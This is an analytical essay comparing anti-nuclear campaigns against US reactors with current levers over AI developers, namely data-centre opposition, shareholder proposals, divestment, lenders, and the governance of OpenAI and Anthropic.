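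Seabrook's first reactor opened anyway, and its licence now runs to 2050. Northeast Utilities agreed to take over the bankrupt company for $2.3 billion, under a plan that raised basic electricity rates by an average of 5.5% a year for seven years, or about 45% in total. The campaign had moved much of the risk from customers to investors, but customers still paid a large part of the cost.

### Shoreham

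The Long Island Lighting Company proposed its Shoreham plant, east of New York City, in the mid-1960s. On 3 June 1979, just over two months after the Three Mile Island accident, 15,000 people demonstrated against it and police arrested more than 600, according to Molloy University's *L.I. How Did We Get Here?*. Construction continued until 1984.

Suffolk County's government was a more formidable opponent. It concluded that people could not evacuate the area safely because Long Island is narrow and congested, with a dead end at its eastern tip. Nuclear Regulatory Commission records show that in February 1983 the county asked the commission to end the licensing case because the county would not prepare an emergency plan. The company ran its own drills, with employees acting as emergency workers. It also argued in court that federal law barred a county from obstructing a reactor in this way,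 but it lost that argument in 1987, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy, Inc. v. County of Suffolk* (1987) reported.

By then the plant had been ready for three years and had run only at very low power for tests. The New York Court of Appeals put its cost at $5.5 billion, compared with $124 million for the smaller version first planned, in *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy, Inc. v. Cuomo* (1991). The court put its carrying costs at about $30 million a month, a rate at which five idle years would cost about $1.8 billion. The company agreed in 1989 to transfer the plant to a state authority for $1, and the authority closed it.

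The federal government had meanwhile changed its rules so that a utility's own evacuation plan could be enough. The NRC authorised Shoreham to operate in April 1989, after the company had agreed to give it up. Opponents had stopped the plant, but the settlement passed most of its roughly $6 billion cost on to Long Island's electricity customers, the people they were trying to protect.

### Diablo Canyon and the Washington default

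California's Diablo Canyon plant opened despite a blockade that led to mass arrests. Its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, was building two reactors on the coast when geologists identified an earthquake fault a few miles offshore. In September 1981 the Abalone Alliance, which modelled itself on the Clamshell Alliance, blockaded the site for about two weeks, and police arrested some 1,900 people. Days later, a company engineer discovered that designers had mixed up the drawings for the twin reactors when calculating the earthquake supports. The NRC suspended the plant's licence that November because of this error, not the blockade. The reactors entered service in 1985 and 1986, at a cost of more than $5 billion. Pacific Gas and Electric was much larger than the New Hampshire company and could bear the expense. In 2022 the state legislature voted to keep the plant running until 2030.

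In Washington State, protesters played a much smaller part in a builder's financial failure. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a public agency that served local utilities, planned five reactors. By 1981 their estimated cost had risen from about $4 billion to nearly $24 billion, while electricity demand had fallen short of forecasts. That November, voters passed a measure requiring public approval for new borrowing. The agency abandoned two of the reactors in January 1982. The state's supreme court then ruled that local utilities had lacked the authority to promise payment for plants that might never produce power, and in July 1983 the agency defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, the largest municipal default in American history at that time. The agency had no shareholders and did not need a profit, but it still had to borrow. It finished only one of the five reactors.

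### Why utilities stopped ordering reactors

American utilities have blamed the end of the reactor boom on many causes, some of which came too late to be the main one. The last orders came in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, so the accident did not end them. Most of the mass occupations also took place after orders had collapsed. Utilities later cancelled or indefinitely deferred every reactor they had ordered after 1975.

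Demand for electricity grew by 7.1% a year between 1960 and 1972 but by only 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982, and utilities found they had planned too many power stations of every kind. They cancelled over 100 reactors between 1972 and 1983, more than twice the number of coal plants they cancelled. Slower growth in demand therefore explains why utilities cut back, but not why they cancelled more reactors than coal plants.

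Cost explains much of the difference. Charles Komanoff, an energy economist whose figures the Office of Technology Assessment used, calculated reactor costs without inflation or interest. A typical reactor still cost more than twice as much per kilowatt in 1978 as in 1971, and the median plant under construction in 1983 was about four times as expensive as the 1971 one. Interest on delayed work therefore cannot account for the increase. Builders were using far more cable, concrete and labour, partly because regulators kept raising safety standards. A 2020 study by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed most of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering and supervision.

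Opponents were partly responsible for the higher standards. In 1972 and 1973, outside critics forced an 18-month hearing on the emergency systems that cool a reactor's core. Bupp called it the watershed event because it exposed defects in designs that utilities had already bought and led to the first of many expensive redesigns. Technical challenges like this probably affected more reactors than any occupation did, because the resulting rules applied nationwide.

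Management also affected construction costs. Among plants due for completion in the 1980s, Shoreham cost about $3,500 per kilowatt and Duke Power's McGuire plant about $840, although both were built under the same federal regulator. Utilities that had built reactors before tended to build the next one more cheaply. Location explains part of the gap, since higher wages and shorter building seasons made north-eastern plants 30% to 40% more expensive.

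Similar protests had different results in other countries. In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, Kitschelt (1986) compared France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany by how easily outsiders could influence policy and how effectively the state could carry it out. In the United States, opponents could use many hearings and courts, and the government was too fragmented to push plants through, so projects stalled. West Germany's government was less open to opponents, but its courts and regional authorities could also delay construction. Sweden was both open to outsiders and effective at carrying out policy, and its governments changed policy. France gave opponents few ways to influence policy and kept building plants.

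James Jasper's *Nuclear Politics* (1990), which compared the United States, Sweden and France, gave protest a smaller role. In Jasper's account, the decisive arguments took place among officials and managers, some of whom believed in the technology for its own sake while others weighed its costs. American utilities answered to investors and rate commissions, so rising costs hit them directly. France's state-owned utility was backed by a government committed to the programme. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb studied 18 countries and found that movements' effects on nuclear programmes depended on public opinion, conflict among elites, political institutions and how achievable the movements' goals were.

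Economics seems to best explain the national decline, since orders fell before protest peaked and the Washington agency failed though it faced little protest. Opponents' actions mattered more for individual plants. Shoreham was finished and licensed to run, but it closed because the county and then the state refused to accept it.

### AI developers and their data centres

Like the utilities of the 1970s, AI developers are vulnerable because they commit huge sums to construction before they know how much customers will want to buy. If opponents delay a data centre (a building full of the computers that train and run AI models), interest accumulates as it did on an idle reactor, and any chips already bought lose value as better ones appear. Unlike a utility, a developer has no captive customers to pay for its mistakes, so its investors would bear more of the loss.

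An AI developer has far more ways around such obstacles than a utility had. Seabrook's owner could not move a half-built reactor to another state, and no rival could sell power to its customers. A developer can rent computing elsewhere, as Anthropic does from SpaceX, and if it falls behind, its customers can buy a competitor's model. No state commission sets a developer's prices. The United States requires no general licence to train or release a model, so critics have no equivalent of an NRC hearing at which to question the design. When the Clamshell Alliance drew attention to Seabrook, other opponents could use that attention to delay the plant through public proceedings. Blockades at AI offices have no comparable proceedings to support them.

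Data centres are the closest modern parallel to nuclear plants because they need land, power and usually local permission. American voters decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres in 2026 up to 4 November, and 46 of the results favoured tighter controls, according to a Ballotpedia count reported by Greenwood (2026) in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*. Gearino (2026), in *How Data Center Opponents Won the Election*, described Ohio as the centre of the movement. On 9 November the city council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its moratorium on applications to build, expand or operate data centres until 30 June 2027. Memphis, where xAI built its Colossus supercomputer, had a temporary pause before the elections and is working on permanent rules.

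This has had some financial effect on developers. McLaren (2026) reported in *Data center cancellations double* that an estimated $64 billion of planned investment was halted in the third quarter of 2026. That is a large sum for three months, but only about 7% of what Anthropic alone has committed to spend on computing and infrastructure. Some of the halted projects will probably be revived elsewhere.

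The argument over who should pay for unfinished reactors has also returned, this time about data centres. A utility may have to build power lines and generating plants for a data centre that later uses less electricity than expected, leaving households with the cost. In July 2025 Ohio's utility commission approved a rule requiring one large utility's new data centre customers to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Like New Hampshire's ban, the rule shifts the risk of a bad forecast away from ordinary customers.

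Local opponents of data centres mostly want lower bills and less pollution, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). A developer can meet those demands by paying for its own power supply or choosing a different town, and then train the same model. Opponents of Shoreham objected to the reactor itself, so closing it gave them what they wanted. AI safety advocates who help to block a data centre may slow a developer down, but they gain no say over how it tests or releases its models.

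## Shareholders and other investors

Anyone who buys voting shares in a listed developer, including campaigners, can vote on its directors and put requests to a shareholder vote. Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic are open to this pressure, as are Amazon and Microsoft, which build AI models of their own. OpenAI is not, because it is still private.

### How a shareholder proposal works

A shareholder proposal is a request that a shareholder puts to a vote at a company's annual meeting. Few shareholders attend, and most vote beforehand on a proxy card, which the company sends out with a document describing each item. Rule 14a-8 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which dates from 1942, requires the company to print qualifying proposals in that document.

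Shareholders need little money to file a proposal. The SEC's rule, *Shareholder proposals*, requires them to have held at least $25,000 of voting shares for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three, and they cannot pool their holdings to qualify. Someone who bought $25,000 of shares in Anthropic's November 2026 offering will therefore have to wait until November 2027 to file, and someone who bought $2,000 until November 2029. Each person may file one proposal of up to 500 words per meeting, and must present it or send someone who will.

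A company can leave a proposal out on any of 13 grounds. Three of them matter most to AI campaigners:

- The proposal concerns the company's ordinary business. The SEC has traditionally made an exception for significant questions of social policy.
- The company has already done most of what the proposal asks.
- Earlier votes on the same subject went badly. The latest vote must have reached 5% if shareholders have voted on the subject once in the past five years, 15% if they have voted twice, and 25% if they have voted three times or more.

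A company that wants to leave a shareholder proposal off its ballot has to give the SEC its reasons. Companies used to ask for a "no-action letter" as well, in which SEC staff said they would not recommend enforcement if the company left the proposal off. Staff stopped answering most of these requests in November 2025 and the rest in August 2026, according to Debevoise's *SEC Ends Rule 14a-8 No-Action Review Process* (2026). Amazon's ballot suggests that the change made proposals easier to exclude. Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025, and four of them still went to a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven and none went to a vote, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote.

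Most shareholder proposals are advisory because state law puts directors in charge of running a company. The SEC concluded long ago that shareholders generally may recommend actions to the board but cannot order them, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) explains. A board can therefore ignore an advisory proposal even if a majority of shareholders vote for it.

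Opponents of the Vietnam War tested the rule on Dow Chemical, which made napalm. A doctors' group that owned Dow shares proposed that the company stop, and Dow left the proposal off its ballot with the SEC's approval. A federal appeals court criticised that decision in 1970. Dow then held the vote, and fewer than 3% supported the proposal. By then the government was already buying its napalm from another company.

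A minority vote can still have some effect, because it shows directors how many investors share a concern. *Shareholder proposals rule 14a-8*, from the Council of Institutional Investors (CII), which represents pension funds and other large investors, says that filers withdraw many proposals after reaching an agreement with the company, so vote counts don't include those successes. Raimonde (2026), in *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals*, credits shareholder campaigns with prompting FedEx to review its executive severance policies and helping to persuade Netflix to put its directors up for re-election every year. Both changes cost the companies far less than delaying an AI model would.

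### What the AI proposals asked for

The first AI proposals did quite well. In December 2023, one on misinformation at Microsoft won 21% of the vote, Fortune (2024) reported. Two months later, 37.5% of Apple's shareholders backed a request for a report on the company's use of AI, according to Sustainable Investor. Support has since fallen. Glass Lewis found that AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta averaged 21.4% of the vote in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026.

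Support fell partly because BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which manage trillions of dollars of other people's shares, have become less willing to back environmental and social proposals. The drop between 2025 and 2026 probably has more to do with which proposals were on the ballot. Support hardly changed for three proposals that went to a vote in both years: it went from 20.1% to 18.4% at Amazon, from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet, and from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta. But there were more AI proposals than ever in 2026, and some got almost no support, including one for a council of workers to advise Amazon on AI, which received 0.001%.

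The requests covered four main subjects:

- **Misinformation.** Arjuna Capital, a small investment firm, led proposals at Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet for reports on the false or misleading content that generative AI can spread. Vancity, a Canadian investor, filed one at Alphabet in 2026.
- **Training data.** The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, asked Alphabet and Meta to assess the risks of using other people's data improperly to train AI.
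- **Energy.** The nonprofit As You Sow and several religious and ethical investors asked Amazon, Alphabet and Meta how they would keep their climate promises while their data centres use more and more electricity.
- **Board oversight.** SHARE (2026), a Canadian nonprofit that works with institutional investors, joined a Danish pension fund and an American fund manager in asking Alphabet to make its audit committee formally responsible for overseeing AI.

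Catastrophic risk is not among the subjects Glass Lewis lists, although some of the campaigners used similar language. The misinformation proposal at Alphabet, published by ICCR, a coalition of mostly religious investors, includes the phrase "existential threat". Open MIC's *'Existential Risks'* is also about misinformation. The board oversight proposal would have covered AI strategy in general, but its concern was human rights, according to the text in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* mentions that AI may pose existential risks to society, then describes new proposals that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle disclose how much money their AI products make.

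The proposal that comes closest to addressing dangerous use is one that Microsoft's shareholders will vote on on 8 December 2026. It asks the company to report how well it detects customers, such as armed forces, who use its AI and cloud services to abuse human rights. A similar request won over 26% of the vote in 2025, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). A request for a developer to publish its tests for catastrophic risks might win about as much support, but investors have not yet shown how they would vote on one.

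### Founder control

At Alphabet and Meta the founders hold most of the votes, so the published results understate what other shareholders think. Suppose the founders hold a share f of the votes and cast them all against a proposal. If every shareholder votes and overall support is s, then support among everyone else is:

s / (1 − f)

f is 52.9% at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta. Other holders have the remaining 47.1% of the votes at Alphabet, where a proposal to give every share one vote won 31.2%, or about 66% of that remainder. The table applies the formula to the main 2026 results.

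| Proposal | Company | Support | Implied support among other holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal voting rights | Alphabet | 31.2% | 66% |
| Equal voting rights | Meta | 26.5% | 68% |
| Data used to train AI | Alphabet | 12.3% | 26% |
| Data used to train AI | Meta | 10.2% | 26% |
| AI misinformation | Alphabet | 9.3% | 20% |
| Climate promises and AI's energy use | Alphabet | 7.4% | 16% |
| Climate promises and AI's energy use | Meta | 6.9% | 18% |
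| AI oversight by the audit committee | Alphabet | 3.7% | 8% |

The 26.5% vote at Meta was for equal voting rights, although some summaries describe it as a vote on AI. No AI proposal at Meta received nearly as much support.

The formula's estimates are too low because many outside shareholders do not vote. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, shows that holders of about 13% of the votes did not vote on the equal voting rights proposal. If the founders voted all their shares, they cast about 60% of the votes that counted, and support among other voters was closer to 79%. The analysis gives 96%, the highest figure the results allow, by assuming that all of Alphabet's ten-vote shares were voted against the proposal, including those the founders don't own. For the proposal on training data, the same two methods give 31% and 38%.

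Outside shareholders could not outvote insiders at Alphabet or Meta even if they all voted together, because they would have at most 47.1% of the vote at Alphabet and 39.2% at Meta. At Anthropic, the co-founders have 50.1% of the vote on most matters, which leaves outsiders just short of a majority.

Founder control also makes it harder to resubmit a proposal. A proposal needs 32% of the outside vote at Alphabet and 38% at Meta to reach 15% overall, and 53% and 64% to reach 25%. The training data proposal has been voted on at least twice at each company without reaching 15%, so both companies could exclude it in 2027.

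Amazon and Microsoft have no controlling shareholder, so campaigners could in principle win a majority vote or replace directors in a binding election. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small fund that owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, won three seats on the company's board because the largest fund managers voted for its candidates. Replacing directors at Alphabet or Meta would require the founders' consent.

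### The plan to abolish Rule 14a-8

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8 and leave shareholder proposals to state law and each company's own rules. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) argues that Congress never gave the agency the power to make such a rule. It also argues that the rule draws the SEC into questions of state law, discourages states from writing their own rules, and is now used to influence companies in ways its creators did not intend. Critics of the rule also complain that many proposals promote political causes and waste managers' time.

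A second change would affect proposals that a company leaves off its proxy card. If someone raises one at the meeting anyway, management could cast the votes of shareholders who returned their cards, unless they had ticked a box to forbid it. The SEC also wants to abolish the notices in which investors publicly argue for a proposal (SEC, 2026). The investors behind the Microsoft human rights proposal used one of these notices.

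The shareholder activist James McRitchie sets out the objections in *Lobby Day* (McRitchie 2026). The SEC estimates that companies would save about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal, but it puts no dollar value on what investors would lose. Boards can often change bylaws without asking shareholders, so they could write their own restrictions on proposals. Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment* reports fears of a "race to the bottom" as states compete to attract companies. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, already allows listed companies based there to accept proposals only from holders of at least $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares. In 1947, a federal appeals court upheld the SEC's authority to make the rule.

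Without the SEC as referee, more disputes may end up in court, where large companies have the advantage. In January 2024 ExxonMobil sued Arjuna Capital over a climate proposal. Arjuna withdrew it, but Exxon kept the case going until the firm promised not to file a similar proposal. But SEC chairman Paul Atkins said the staff's absence in 2026 "did not create the chaos that many feared", according to ESG Dive.

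Comments on the plan closed on 20 November. By 1 December the SEC had not taken a final vote, though McRitchie thought one could come before the 2027 meetings. Some companies may keep accepting proposals voluntarily. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). Abolishing the rule would hurt AI campaigners most at companies like Amazon, where they could conceivably win a vote. At Alphabet and Meta they would mainly lose publicity.

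### Private talks with large investors

Pension funds and sovereign wealth funds (which invest a country's savings) usually raise concerns with a company in private before they vote against it. Their size gets them meetings with directors. In *Active Ownership* (2015), Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li studied 2,152 such approaches by one large investor to American companies between 1999 and 2009. The investor succeeded in 18% of them. The requests concerned environmental, social and governance matters, and few would have required a company to give up its main business.

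Diversified funds have a financial reason to care about catastrophic risk that the founder of a single company lacks. Suppose a fund has 5% of its money in one developer. Releasing a model early would raise that company's value by 10% but carry a 1% chance of a disaster that would halve the value of everything else the fund owns. The fund gains 0.5% of its portfolio from the early release and loses an expected 0.475% from the risk, so it roughly breaks even. At a 2% chance of disaster, the fund would lose almost twice as much as it gained. Someone who owned only the developer's shares would still want the early release unless the disaster also ruined the developer.

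This reasoning has produced little pressure so far. The funds would have to believe the risk was that high, and their managers are usually judged on this year's returns. Climate change raises the same issue, and investors have had decades to act on it. Investors for Paris Compliance, a Canadian group that pressed banks and large polluters to keep their climate promises, decided in May 2026 to wind down. It concluded that investor pressure "only works at the margins" without stronger laws, Raimonde reported.

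Funds that invest before a company goes public are in a stronger position, because they can set conditions before handing over the money. Singapore's GIC, Qatar's sovereign fund and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan all invested in Anthropic in 2025. Such negotiations are confidential, so outsiders can rarely tell whether safety came up.

### Divestment

Divestment means selling a company's shares, or refusing to buy them, as a protest. Climate and anti-nuclear campaigners have used it much more than AI safety groups have. The main argument against it, as with the nuclear weapons makers, is that the shares go to someone who worries less about the risks. If a critic sold its Alphabet shares, the company would have one fewer critical shareholder but would lose no money, since it sold its shares to the public long ago.

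Widespread selling could lower the share price and make it more expensive for the company to raise new money, but the evidence suggests that this effect is small. Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan studied the boycott of companies doing business in apartheid South Africa and found little visible effect on their share prices. *The Impact of Impact Investing*, by Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen, calculates that ethical investors own too small a share of the market to change companies' cost of capital enough to affect their plans. It recommends that these investors keep their shares and use their votes.

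That advice is weaker for companies that founders control. A fund that sells its Alphabet shares gives up votes that could never have outvoted the founders. It could also sell almost everything and keep the $2,000 of stock that lets it file proposals. Supporters of divestment also say it is meant to stigmatise a company, which may make politicians more willing to regulate it and graduates less keen to work there.

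Frontier developers also depend on new money more than most targets of divestment, and refusing to buy shares that a company is about to issue affects it directly. If investors' reluctance had cut Anthropic's offering price by 10%, the company would have raised about $9.4 billion less from the same number of shares. That is 13% of the $70 billion it must spend on computing and infrastructure within a year. A campaign would struggle to lower the price that much, because bargain hunters would start buying well before then. Even so, campaigners are likely to have more effect before OpenAI's planned offering than after it.

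### Lawsuits by investors

Shareholders can sue a company whose false statements cost them money. *Shareholders say Microsoft’s AI story doesn’t match reality as Azure's growth plateaus* (Okemwa, 2026) reports that Microsoft investors sued in June 2026, alleging that the company had exaggerated the success of its Copilot assistant and of its partnership with OpenAI. A similar case about safety would have to show that a developer knowingly or recklessly made a false statement important to investors, and that shareholders lost money when the truth came out.

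The last requirement is a problem for campaigners. If a developer secretly skipped a safety test it had promised, investors might welcome the earlier release and push the share price up, leaving nobody with a loss to sue over. The threat of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to promise less.

In a derivative lawsuit, shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it properly. Alphabet settled one in 2025 over its violations of competition law, agreeing to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance and to set up a board committee on risk. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests that the AI oversight proposal may have influenced the company to create its Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, but the settlement is a more likely explanation. The lawsuit therefore seems to have changed Alphabet's board more than any AI proposal has. But government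 action strongly supported the lawsuit, since American courts had already ruled against Google in two competition cases.

### Lenders

Technology companies have borrowed heavily to build data centres in 2026, which gives banks and bondholders a possible say in AI safety. Lenders have more reason than shareholders to fear a disaster. Both may lose everything if a risky model ruins the company, but if it succeeds, shareholders may make a fortune while lenders only get their interest. Lenders can refuse a loan, charge more for it or attach conditions.

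Lenders have little influence in practice over the richest developers. Alphabet's operations brought in $164.7 billion in cash in 2025, enough to cover the $91.4 billion it spent on equipment and buildings without borrowing. Many data centre loans also go to separate companies rather than to the developers. In October 2025, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl formed a joint venture to own a $27 billion data centre in Louisiana, which Meta rents. The venture's lenders depend on Meta's rent, and what Meta trains there hardly affects them.

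Banks have sometimes put social conditions on loans. Those that follow the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard from 2003, check the environmental and social effects of large projects before lending. A data centre can fall under the standard, but the checks cover issues such as pollution and effects on local communities, not the behaviour of AI models. Four of the largest American banks left the Equator Principles in 2024.

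A bank could also offer a developer a cheaper loan for meeting safety targets, as some banks already do for companies that cut emissions. The usual discount is a few hundredths of a percentage point. On a $10 billion loan, a discount of 0.05 points would save the borrower $5 million a year, too little to persuade a developer to delay a model.

Debt may make developers less cautious, because interest still comes due during a pause, as it did at Seabrook. A developer that had borrowed $50 billion at 6% would owe $3 billion a year in interest while paused, and its lenders would probably urge it to resume.

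## Boards, charters and the officials who enforce them

Outside shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, and OpenAI has no public shareholders. Campaigners can still appeal to the people legally responsible for a company's purpose, and its legal form determines who they are. Directors of an ordinary company answer to its shareholders, who can sue them. A charity has no shareholders, so a state attorney general protects its assets on the public's behalf and can sue its directors, which members of the public usually cannot do.

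Because OpenAI began as a charity in 2015, campaigners could later petition two elected attorneys general about it. Anthropic has always been a for-profit company, so its critics mostly have to persuade the people who run it.

### Sam Altman's dismissal and return

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit controlled its commercial arm. The nonprofit's directors had a duty to make advanced AI benefit humanity, not to enrich investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no vote on the board. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, for not being "consistently candid" with it.

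Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, Fortune (2026) reported. Microsoft had offered to hire them. Many also had money at stake, because the crisis put in doubt a planned sale of staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Investors pressed for Altman's return too. He was back after four days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board, as Stokel-Walker recounted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

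The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't run OpenAI without staff or the computing power that Microsoft supplied. In terms of Baron and Diermeier's model, the employees' threat to leave was highly credible, and carrying it out would have left the company with very little.

Fortune reported that safety concerns played a part in the board's decision, while an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how staff would react if a board halted a dangerous model and explained why. The directors gave almost no public explanation in 2023, so employees had little reason to side with them.

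### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would have received shares and spent the proceeds on charitable work, but it would have lost control of the business. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, to accept the plan. Either could have gone to court to stop it.

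EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of mostly Californian nonprofits and labour groups, asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate and to protect the charity's assets, if necessary by moving them to an independent organisation. State officials had set a precedent in the 1990s, when they made the health insurer Blue Cross of California endow two independent foundations with more than $3 billion as it became a for-profit company.

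A second group, Not For Private Gain, included former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton. In an open letter in April 2025, it urged both attorneys general to block the plan and keep the nonprofit in control. Another open letter, in August, asked whether OpenAI would keep its profit caps, which had limited the first investors to 100 times their money, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit.

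In May 2025, after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed that its nonprofit would keep control of the company. In October the attorneys general allowed a revised restructuring plan to go ahead, on conditions that gave the campaigners some of what they wanted.

| Request | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit keeps control | Granted: the OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove every director of the business |
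| The mission comes before profit | Granted for safety and security decisions only |
| The nonprofit's directors are independent of the business | Mostly not granted: many directors sit on both boards |
| Profits above a cap go to the nonprofit | Not granted: the caps ended, and the Foundation received a 26% stake |
| An independent charity receives the assets | Not granted |

The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the time. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement offers stronger protection than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly distributing grants. But she worried about the directors who sit on both boards, since "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

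The coalitions supplied legal arguments and made it politically harder for the two attorneys general, both elected, to approve the original plan, but they were not solely responsible for the outcome. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over the same plan, and in February 2025 a group he led offered $97.4 billion for the assets the nonprofit controlled, which made it harder for OpenAI to assign them a low value. The attorneys general also benefited from a deadline, because SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had reserved the right to halve a $40 billion funding round if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. As at Seabrook, officials could make waiting very expensive for the company by delaying a decision.

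### The power to halt a release

Bonta's agreement with OpenAI also confirmed the powers of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds. If the committee does not intervene, Altman or a designated alternative decides whether to release the model, advised by an internal group of safety staff.

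It is unclear whether the committee has ever halted a release. It could influence a release privately, for example by asking for more tests, and outsiders might never find out. Aprill pointed out that companies like OpenAI do not have to disclose much about their governance. Advocates therefore cannot easily tell whether the power they won has changed any decision.

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the commercial one. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends commercial board meetings only as a non-voting observer. Both are obvious people for safety advocates to approach, and neither has a duty to commercial shareholders. In a serious dispute, however, they would need support from other directors, and the company would still need its staff. OpenAI also agreed to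 notify the attorneys general before significantly changing its governance, so campaigners may have another chance to object.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic and the commercial arm of OpenAI are now both Delaware public benefit corporations. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that directors of such a company must weigh shareholders' returns, the company's stated purpose, and the interests of the people its conduct affects.

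The law does not specify how much weight each interest should receive. A board could argue that it had struck a balance whether it delayed a model for a year or released it early. Courts will generally accept a decision if the directors informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and did not choose something that no person of sound judgment would approve. The duty rarely forces directors to give up revenue for safety, but it gives them a good defence if they do so and investors sue.

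Only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic's public offering therefore made it much easier to sue. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Anthropic, and 2% of that is about $19 billion. At the offering price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. Plaintiffs can pool their holdings, unlike people who file shareholder proposals, so a group of campaigners could plausibly reach the threshold. Winning would be much harder because courts leave so much to directors' judgment.

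People who own no shares cannot enforce the balance, even if the company's conduct affects them. Directors must consider their interests but owe them no legally enforceable duty. If they did, anyone with a view about the public good could sue over any decision. Someone injured by a model might have an ordinary claim for damages, but only after the harm, and it would not let them challenge the board's general approach to safety. An attorney general also lacks the special role that charity law provides. At OpenAI, the Foundation can replace directors who neglect the mission, so it has less need to go to court.

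### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the general vote. It gives them no claim on profits, and selling more stock to the public does not dilute it. Lichtenberg noted that a founder could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still have a say in how the group votes.

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to balance the public's interests against those of shareholders. The trust has a separate share that lets it choose a majority of the company's board. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely.

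Press accounts differ on how many directors the trust can freely choose. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), for example, gave it four of the seven. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the final prospectus also gives it four, but one of them needs additional approval. The trust can therefore freely choose three.

凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology site TechCrunch, explains that under this condition, Anthropic's employees decide by vote if the board's nominating committee rejects the trust's choice for that seat. They also vote if the trust wants to remove that director without alleging misconduct. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, is on the committee. A founder can therefore help block the trust's choice. A majority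 takes four seats, so this one could decide who controls the board. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

In October 2026 the trust had chosen three of the six sitting directors, one short of a majority. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could usually break a tie under the charter in force before the offering. The trust could have gained a fourth vote by filling another of its seats, which had been vacant since May.

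The trust can advise the company and choose directors, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that it has no authority over daily management or strategy. The board has a safety and risk committee, but Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the prospectus did not seem to state explicitly that the board decides whether to release a dangerous model. OpenAI's committee has a clearer power to intervene.

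Mowshowitz called Anthropic's trust a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its four members in October were a global health executive, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, the head of a national security think tank and a physicist. Christiano, an AI specialist, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024 and now helps oversee Anthropic's main rival. Trustees don't need AI expertise to choose competent directors, but those without it may depend more on management's account of a model's risks.

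### Protection from investors and from critics

The argument for insulating a company from its shareholders is that they may object when safety costs them money. Anthropic's founders wrote in a letter accompanying the prospectus that the company would keep the option of moving more slowly to make its systems safer, even if that put it at a competitive disadvantage. They gave the example of a model they initially held back from wide release because of its hacking abilities. An investment fund that disliked such decisions could try to replace the directors at a company without special shares, but the attempt would fail at Anthropic.

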